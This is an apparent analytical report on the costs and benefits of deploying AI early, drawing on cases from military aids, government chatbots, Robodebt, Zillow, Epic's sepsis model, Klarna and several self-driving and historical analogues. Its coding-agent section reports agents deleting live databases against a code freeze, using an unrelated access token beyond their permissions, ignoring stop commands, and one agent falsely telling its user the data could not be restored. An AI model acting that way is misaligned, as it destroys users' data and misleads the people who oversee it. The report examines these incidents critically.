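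The case for deploying quickly therefore depends on whether the army would notice a failure and then stop using the system. It would notice if a drone defence missed drones, but it may not notice when a targeting aid labels the wrong building with high confidence, unless somebody checks what the strike hit and records the mistake. Rapid deployment is easiest to defend where such records exist, so the missing data on Maven matters more than its old score.

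Testing a system before use doesn't catch every failure. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry use the case to warn against fielding systems before anyone knows how they fail, but they also note that the Patriot had been tested for decades. The batteries ran largely automatically, and when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question their sensor readings. A test of the software alone could easily miss a failure that depends on how people use it.

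The main objection to the case for speed is that an unreliable weapon or decision aid gives no advantage. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the commercial models the department has bought would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems. Kane and Chaudhry add that soldiers learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified and then work around it, so skipping tests doesn't even speed up adoption.

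This reply goes too far if it means that only highly reliable systems are useful. An aid that is right 60% of the time can still help an analyst who knows that figure, checks every result and would otherwise search thousands of images unaided. An analyst who doesn't know the figure can't tell how much checking is enough. Deterrence complicates both sides of the argument because it depends on what an enemy believes. An unreliable weapon may deter an attack for years if the enemy thinks it works. But if the army's own leaders also think it works, they may accept a war they would otherwise have avoided.

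### American rules for civilian agencies

Most federal agencies aren't competing with an enemy, but their use of AI has also grown quickly, reportedly more than doubling between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). That was before the Trump administration ordered agencies to speed up, so the order can't have started the growth.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It tells agencies to remove barriers to AI and adopt it faster, but keeps stricter rules for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely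 effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who run it, ensure that a person can intervene, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

The memorandum requires an agency to test a vendor's model even if the agency can't see inside it, for example by asking the model questions and checking the answers. But the memorandum sets no maximum failure rate, so an agency can find frequent errors and decide that they are acceptable.

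An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after concluding in writing that it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Impeding critical operations is a broad ground, and the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the safeguards under certain conditions. The exemption is sensible if the pilot is meant to measure how the system performs, but less so if the agency is calling an early launch a pilot.

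The rules don't apply to national security systems. The White House order of June 2026 calls for a separate policy on those systems that is consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

### New York City's chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The city called it a pilot, but anyone could use it. The city announced the chatbot together with a plan for AI in city government that it promoted as the first of its kind, which suggests it wanted to look modern. It also had a practical reason, since its rules for small businesses are hard to follow.

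In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit news site, reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. It said landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three. These were ordinary questions for such a tool. A city lawyer who checked its answers to the fifty most common questions would probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

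The city doesn't appear to have published an error rate from before the launch. When the reporters asked about the mistakes, a spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers. A count of accurate answers can't show how often a system fails, because it leaves out the wrong ones.

The mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online. He conceded that some answers were wrong but argued that a new technology has to be used for real before anyone can fix its faults. That is reasonable for failures that testers couldn't have foreseen, but it hardly applies to questions about tips and cash. The city strengthened its warnings not to treat the answers as legal advice, which left business owners to do the checking that the chatbot was supposed to save them.

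New York's city government has no competitors, so it could have taken the chatbot down for a few months and suffered little more than embarrassment. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. He called it practically unusable, put its cost at about half a million dollars and counted the closure among his savings. This decision was easier for him because he had not launched the chatbot and did not have to defend it.

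### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which predates the current wave of AI, shows how much harm a government can do when it rushes to save money. The scheme used automated data-matching and simple arithmetic to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The government approved it in 2015 to save more than a billion Australian dollars, expanded it in 2016 and largely ended it in late 2019.

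The scheme's main error was to average people's annual income. Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the year, so the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and she would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. People in her position had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

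In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way had no valid legal basis. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

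A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging didn't comply with the law, and that the proposal ministers approved left out this warning. From 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The commission also heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

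The government in this case wanted savings, and nobody involved feared a rival. Its accounts recorded false debts as savings until a court intervened. More testing of the software would not have helped much, because the software did what its designers had asked. Officials could have found the fault by comparing a few hundred calculated debts with people's payslips, but only if they had counted a false debt as a failure.

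## What has happened to organisations that adopted AI early?

Some companies and hospitals that adopted AI early lost money on it, and others found that it worked much worse than the vendor had said. Court filings, hospital studies and public apologies document a few of these cases well. In only one of them, Zillow's home-buying business, is there good evidence that a rival hastened the decision to adopt AI. In the others, managers seem to have wanted lower costs or to have trusted a vendor.

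### Zillow's attempt to catch up with Opendoor

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell, using algorithms to help set its offers. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back, and it expected to lose at least another $240 million in the fourth. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

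Zillow knew roughly how accurate its algorithm was because it could compare its estimates with the prices homes sold for. In mid-2021 it published a median error of 6.9% for homes that weren't on the market, meaning half of those estimates missed the eventual sale price by more than that. Its home-buying business aimed to keep its average profit or loss within about 2% per home. Errors several times that size on individual homes would not necessarily ruin the business, since overpayments and underpayments could cancel out over thousands of homes.

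Homeowners choose which offers to accept, so a company can overpay even if its estimates are right on average. If half of its offers are 7% too high and half are 7% too low, and owners accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of 4.2% on the homes it buys. Zillow also had to forecast prices several months ahead, and a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every home at once.

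Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, attributed the failure of its home-buying business to the difficulty of forecasting, but investors who sued the company blamed its managers. According to their allegations, which a federal court summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), Barton set a target of 5,000 homes a month in 2019 and acknowledged that Zillow was behind Opendoor and Offerpad, which had entered the market a few years earlier. The investors alleged that by 2021 Zillow was missing its targets because its offers were too low. They said managers then started "Project Ketchup", which raised offers well above the prices that the algorithms and the company's own analysts had suggested, by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August.

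Zillow's own accounts suggest that such increases could explain much of the loss, and a more accurate algorithm would not have protected the company from managers overriding it. Zillow's revenue from the business that quarter was about $387,000 per home sold, so an extra 4% to 8% would be between $15,000 and $31,000. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought in the quarter. This comparison is rough because Zillow bought some of those homes after August, and the homes it bought may have differed in price from those it sold.

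The court allowed most of the case to proceed, which means the judge found the claims plausible but does not prove them. The case was on hold from November 2024, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm. Even so, a public volume target, an admission of being behind and a project named after catching up are stronger evidence of rivalry than any survey of chief executives.

Zillow entered the market after Opendoor but gained little of the usual second-mover advantage, because it could see its rival's growth but not its pricing errors. Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reports that Opendoor later agreed to pay $39 million to settle investors' claims that it had misled them about its own pricing algorithm, and that a judge approved the deal in January 2026. Opendoor stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing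 market turned. Zillow rushed to expand but then pulled out, which Adner and Levinthal found many firms fail to do.

### Epic's sepsis warnings

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model's accuracy was 76% according to Epic but only 63% according to outside researchers. These figures are the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, not the share of its warnings that were correct. Scoring patients at random would give 50%.

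The lower figure comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which checked 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them involving sepsis. In a summary of the earlier research, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the usual alert setting, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At these rates, in 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would catch 23 cases and miss 47. It would also flag about 170 patients who didn't have sepsis.

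Epic and the researchers disagreed mainly because they defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order may look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

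Nobody has counted how many patients the weak model harmed, and it may have helped some. Epic (2021) cites an independent randomised trial in one emergency department, where the model's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A randomised trial is a stronger design than a comparison of scores, but the warnings in this one also went to pharmacists. A model that misses most cases can still be useful if a trained person acts on the ones it catches. The trial shows that one hospital found a good way to use the model, but not that the hundreds of others that had it did too.

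Epic released a revised model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and calculated the old model's scores for comparison. The table gives the range across the four systems when each system's alert level is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

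| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score (0.5 is chance) | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model was better at every site, but most of its warnings were still false. Hospitals also needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to issue an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until the score reached 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The model also couldn't score some patients reliably in their first hour, before a blood test came back, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan fell within that period.

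How researchers count alerts matters as much as how they define sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives the revised model a ranking score of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts. On the second measure, staff would get about 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager choosing a system might look at the first score, even though the second would matter more to the nurses who answer the alerts.

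Early adoption also made the later test less reliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both models without showing doctors the warnings, because the warnings could influence doctors' orders, which helped to define a case of sepsis. But the hospitals already depended on the warnings and couldn't switch them off. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the first outside study found that it performed poorly.

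STAT, a medical news site, found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments encouraged hospitals to adopt Epic's sepsis model quickly but gave them no reason to check it first. Hospitals don't appear to have adopted it out of fear of other hospitals. Epic replied that the model saved lives and that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system after it began using the model, but a fall over time could have other causes, such as better training.

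### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month, which Klarna said was the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and came back with the same problem 25% less often. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

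Klarna had a month of average satisfaction scores for its AI assistant, but such averages can mislead. If the assistant takes the easy questions and people take the hard ones, equal scores don't show that the assistant would do well with hard questions. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

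Klarna kept the assistant and used it more, although many accounts treat this episode as a retreat from AI. The company reversed only its reluctance to hire people for the remaining work. In late 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million. The savings are Klarna's own estimate and don't account for customers who left after a bad chat, so the project may have been less profitable than it looks. Still, it seems to have succeeded overall, despite a costly mistake.

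Siemiatkowski has said that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and the company was preparing to go public. Both suggest that he wanted Klarna to be seen as the first to adopt AI, but they don't show that he feared another payments company would adopt it sooner.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, IT Pro reports. The bank reversed the decision within weeks. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, staff saw that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union says that it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to share its call volumes.

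The bank then withdrew the cuts. It told the HR magazine HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologised and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with a payment. The financial cost was probably small for a large bank, but some employees had worked there for decades and spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs.

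Both sides' figures could be right. If calls would otherwise have risen by 5,000 a week and the bot answered 2,000 of them, the remaining staff would still have had 3,000 more calls a week than before. But the bank's own figure didn't justify cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take 333 hours a week, which is the work of about nine people. To occupy 45 people, each call would have to last about 50 minutes. A manager could have worked this out without testing the bot.

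These accounts contain no evidence that a competing bank hurried the decision. The bank reversed only the job cuts, the part of the project that would have been hardest to undo later.

### Coding agents that deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze when he had forbidden any changes. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

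Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating test and live data is a standard precaution in software, and Replit could have known that some customers would want it without first learning how often its agent made mistakes.

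Nine months later, a similar accident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder describes it in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, an agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem during a routine task on test data. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, in nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and its backups.

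Crane's latest separate backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data from its own disaster backups. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when software sent the same command, the volume was deleted at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to deletions by software too. It also concedes that its token page made it too easy to create a token with access to everything in an account; Crane thought his could only manage web addresses.

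By the time he wrote, Crane knew of similar accidents. He lists earlier deletions by Cursor's agent and a bug, which a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, in which the agent kept running commands after a user told it to stop. He had relied on written safety rules, which the agent broke, and on protections that Cursor advertised. Railway's chief executive told him that the company had tests for this kind of accident. The agent had used an older route that bypassed Railway's safeguards.

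This arrangement would have been unsafe even with a low failure rate. If an agent made a destructive mistake once in 100,000 tasks, one company would almost certainly not see it in a pilot. But if 10,000 companies each gave the agent 50 tasks a day, there would be five such mistakes every day. The 48-hour delay protects all of these companies even if nobody knows the failure rate.

Crane blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds protections, and he notes that Railway advertised its own connection for agents the day before the accident. The advertisement shows that Railway was eager for customers who use agents, but not that either vendor skipped a safeguard because it feared a rival. Crane had simply bought a popular tool.

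### How common is failure?

The best-known figure, that 95% of generative AI projects show no return, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in July 2025. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior managers at conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. It found that only 5% of organisations had put a task-specific AI tool into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

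The 95% of organisations that did not succeed include those that never tried such a tool. According to the same report, 60% had considered one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had succeeded. The success rate was therefore one in four among organisations that ran a pilot, compared with one in twenty overall. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use.

The sample is also small. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three, which is compatible with a true share between about 1% and 15%. The researchers relied on what people told them instead of company accounts, and described the figures as only "directionally accurate". They looked for returns about six months after the pilot, which may be too early for a system that changes how people work. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report recommends such systems as the remedy.

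A cancelled pilot isn't necessarily a failure, since the chance to cancel is what made the airline's pilot worth paying for. An industry in which every pilot succeeded would probably be running too few of them. The relevant measure of haste is the number of organisations that fully launched a system and then regretted it, which *The GenAI Divide* doesn't count.

The research firm Gartner found that just 3% of organisations had achieved their desired cost savings from AI, according to Kelly (2026), in *'Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point'*. The article's headline misstates this as 3% recording any savings. A company that hoped to save $10 million and saved $6 million would have missed its target but still done well, so Gartner's figure depends as much on what managers expected as on what AI did. More than a third of projects also ran over budget, which is common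 for software projects of any kind.

In an October 2026 study, BSI, the British standards body, found that three in four organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year, a figure it repeats in *Human by Design* (2026). Only 38% had a programme for governing AI. The study also found that fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents, according to *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026). BSI sells training and certification in managing AI, so it benefits if companies find these numbers worrying.

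The share of organisations that had at least one failure is a poor measure of reliability because it depends on how much they use AI. An organisation has a 75% chance of at least one failure in a year if it uses AI 1,000 times and the system fails about once in 720 uses, or if it uses AI 100,000 times and the system fails about once in 72,000. The share also counts trivial errors alongside serious ones unless the definition of failure excludes them. Organisations with no process for recording incidents may not know that they have had any, so the true share could be higher than 75%.

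The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, records individual cases instead and numbers them in order. Lemkin's accident (AI Incident Database, *SaaStr*) is number 1152, and the PocketOS deletion nine months later is number 1469. The database was adding about 35 incidents a month worldwide, including some unrelated to companies adopting AI. If three-quarters of just 10,000 companies have a failure each year, that is at least 7,500 failures, and the database would hold fewer than 6% of them.

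The records that the AI Incident Database does hold are often second-hand. Its *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news article that dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. The AI-written summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

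### Why the known failures are a poor sample

Each of these failures became public for reasons largely unrelated to its severity. Zillow had to report its losses to shareholders. University researchers had access to hospital records and could publish what they found. Commonwealth Bank's staff had a union, and Crane had lost faith in his supplier and had an online audience. A company that quietly withdraws a poor chatbot after three months has no such reason to tell anyone, and newspapers are unlikely to report on a chatbot that works well.

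Some failures stay hidden even from the organisation. A hospital learns about false sepsis alerts when nurses complain, but it can't easily identify a patient who would have survived with an earlier warning. Public accounts of success aren't representative either, since companies write most of them. Klarna announced its AI assistant's results after a month, but took more than a year to talk about lower quality.

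News coverage can also make early adoption look more dangerous than it is, even when every story is accurate. Suppose 1,000 companies deploy an AI system in its first year and 50 of them fail badly. Another 1,000 deploy it a year later, and 40 of those fail badly. Journalists cover 20 of the first group's failures but only five of the second's, because by then the story is familiar. A reader would conclude that early adopters were four times as likely to fail, when the real rates were 5% and 4%.

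A fair test would compare early adopters with similar organisations that waited, but these seldom exist because the organisations that adopt first differ from the rest. Some have better engineers and would do well whenever they started. Others are in trouble and looking for a solution. According to the investors' complaint, Zillow began buying homes because its main business was growing slowly and its share price had stalled. A company in that position might have lost money on whatever it tried next.

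Epic's two models come closest to a fair comparison because researchers scored the same patients with both. A hospital that waited for the revised model would have got roughly twice as many correct warnings for each false one and avoided four years of a weaker system. But the comparison leaves out any benefit its patients would have missed while it waited. The randomised trial suggests the original model may have saved lives in some emergency departments. If it did, waiting would have meant more deaths there. To measure this effect, researchers would need outcomes from similar hospitals that used no model between 2018 and 2022.

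## When has waiting paid off, and when has it cost more than it saved?

Most AI systems are too new to show whether organisations that waited to deploy them will end up better off. Aircraft, medicines and consumer goods have longer histories, and self-driving cars have now driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers. In several of these cases the slower party did better, but the reason may be a better product, more money or luck rather than the wait.

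### The Comet and the Boeing 707

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. In January 1954 one broke up in flight near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. In April another broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

Metal fatigue caused the Comet crashes. Pressurising a cabin stretches its metal skin on every flight, and small cracks can grow until the skin tears. Investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including about 1,200 real ones. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

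De Havilland had tested for fatigue too. By September 1953, more than a year after the Comet entered service, a section of its cabin had withstood about 18,000 simulated flights. But engineers had earlier tested the same section at much higher pressures, which changed the metal around the windows and slowed later cracking, so the section resisted fatigue better than the cabins in service. Another year of waiting wouldn't have helped de Havilland if it had kept trusting that result. It needed to test an ordinary cabin, which took the investigators only weeks.

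Boeing's 707 entered service in October 1958, after a public inquiry had explained the crashes of de Havilland's Comet. Passengers and crews had died in those crashes, and British taxpayers had paid for the investigation. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled American manufacturers telling him that the same thing would have happened to them without the lessons from the Comet.

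But Boeing's board approved a jet prototype in April 1952, before the Comet's first commercial flight, so Boeing hadn't held back to learn from de Havilland. The 707 also carried about twice as many passengers as even the improved Comet of 1958, so airlines might well have preferred it even if no Comet had crashed. Douglas, another American manufacturer, committed to a jet later than Boeing and sold fewer. A later firm can avoid an earlier firm's fatal mistake, but this case is weak evidence that a firm should try to be late.

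### Cruise and Waymo

In 2023 two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise was running or testing cars in more than a dozen cities, while Waymo concentrated on a few. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reports.

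On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, as it might after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It accused the company of leaving out the dragging when it described the crash, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. GM, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

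One crash can't show that Waymo's cars were safer than Cruise's. By the end of October 2023, Waymo had driven about 7 million miles without a driver, and Cruise about 5 million. If the crash was equally likely to happen on any of those miles, there was a 42% chance that it would happen to Cruise. Techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023) quotes the investor Reilly Brennan as saying that outsiders might not be able to compare the two companies' technical merits, but that California had now drawn the distinction for them.

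Waymo also started early. Google began the project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed, and opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Waymo learned mainly from its own cars, at Alphabet's expense and at some risk to other road users. Whatever it learned from Cruise came from a crash that injured a woman, and was probably more about dealing with regulators than about driving. Slow expansion may have helped Waymo, but its longer experience, Alphabet's money and Cruise's false report explain the outcome at least as well.

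### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been taking since 1957. The law gave the FDA 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly sent it back because the evidence of safety was too weak. In early 1961 she read a report from Britain that the drug could damage nerves, and in May she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

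In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its manufacturer withdrew it there. Worldwide, about 10,000 children were born with such defects, and many died soon after birth. The FDA counted 17 of these children in the United States. The knowledge that protected American families came from the harm done to families in West Germany, Britain and other countries.

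Waiting explains the thalidomide result better than it explains Boeing's or Waymo's. The drug didn't improve during the delay, and the FDA only learned more about it. But the delay worked because Kelsey was asking for evidence and because other countries were already using the drug. If every country had waited without testing thalidomide in pregnancy, none would have learned of the danger.

Thalidomide reached American patients even while its approval was delayed. Richardson-Merrell gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and they gave it to about 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. Many of the doctors kept no proper records, so patients were exposed to the risks of a trial but little was learned that could justify those risks.

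### How often do pioneers fail?

Famous cases can't show how often going first benefits a firm, because people remember the dramatic ones. Golder and Tellis tried to measure this in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) for products from chewing gum to video recorders. Earlier research had credited market pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, with an average market share of about 30%. But much of it covered only firms that still existed, and relied on those firms to say whether they had been first. In one widely used database, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, including several that sold the same product.

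Golder and Tellis used sources written when each market was young, so that they could include firms that had since disappeared. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, and looked for independent accounts that agreed. Trommer's Red Letter, for example, preceded Miller Lite by 14 years, though many people believed Miller Lite was the first light beer.

The researchers studied 50 product categories and had full data for 36. They also recorded each category's early leader, the firm with the largest market share when sales first grew quickly.

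| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Counting failed firms made a large difference, since the pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%. With only 36 categories, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 32% and 63%. Still, the researchers didn't choose categories to make pioneers look bad. One of their three samples consisted of markets with famous pioneers such as Xerox, and 29% of the pioneers failed even there. (Xerox turned out not to have been first.)

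Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but this doesn't show that waiting is the better strategy. The comparison brings back the survivorship bias that Golder and Tellis had removed, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it succeeded, and the table leaves out all the other followers. If 20 firms follow a pioneer and only one survives, following is far riskier than pioneering, even if the survivor leads the market.

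Some research comparing pioneers with ordinary followers has not found that going second is generally safer. Golder and Tellis cite a study of Iowa newspapers in which first entrants survived longer than second entrants in successful markets, but the two groups survived equally long when all markets were counted. Later work on industrial goods found that the time pioneers had without competitors usually offset the extra risk of going first.

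The kind of product also matters. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers in durable goods failed, against 28% in goods such as soap and food, and suggested that technology changes faster in durables. Similarly, *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that, across 36 categories, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later versions of the product improved greatly. They also did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and better where buyers wanted variety.

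Being late isn't enough to overtake a pioneer. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) explains that a latecomer can do so by finding a better market position or by innovating, as Gillette did in safety razors.

These findings apply more directly to AI developers than to adopters. A developer that enters early can lose its customers to a better model, but a hospital that adopts AI early can usually buy the better model too. Golder and Tellis also measured market share rather than profit, so some pioneers may have earned a good return before they failed.

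### Would waiting for safer cars cost lives?

The best-known argument against waiting comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they modeled American road deaths across 500 possible futures. In every one, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

| | Release early | Wait |
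|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the scenario where the cars are released early, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. They improve partly because wide use exposes them to more roads and weather, which their makers can learn from.

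A simpler calculation shows why waiting leads to so many more deaths in this model. Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without self-driving cars. If the cars drive 1% of all miles and are 10% safer than people, they save 40 lives a year. If they later drive 80% of all miles and are 90% safer, they save 28,800 a year. If releasing the cars a year later also delays their later spread and safety improvements by a year, any fixed period will include one fewer of the later years, when the cars save the most lives.

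The result therefore depends heavily on whether a late start also delays widespread use. If safer cars won buyers over quickly, waiting would do much less harm. In the second future, Kalra and Groves allow for some catching up by having the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve, so users have to supply those assumptions.

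A serious crash could also turn the public against self-driving cars. Kalra thinks the right policy is probably between releasing cars that are barely better than people and waiting for near-perfection. Using the figures in the table, early release would still save more lives on average unless it had more than a 47% chance of causing a backlash that eliminated its entire benefit. Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, but RAND states that he had no influence on the research.

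Kalra and Groves compared policies under which every car on sale is already safer than the average driver, so their model does not support releasing cars whose safety is unknown. They acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that point. Kalra and Paddock had calculated a year earlier that proving it by test driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles.

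### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reports. They had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury. If each of those miles replaced one that a person would have driven, keeping the cars off the road until now would have led to about 841 more injury crashes.

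That condition is only partly true, because robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. The record is also too short for a reliable comparison of deaths, since at the average American rate, human drivers would have caused only about three over 271 million miles.

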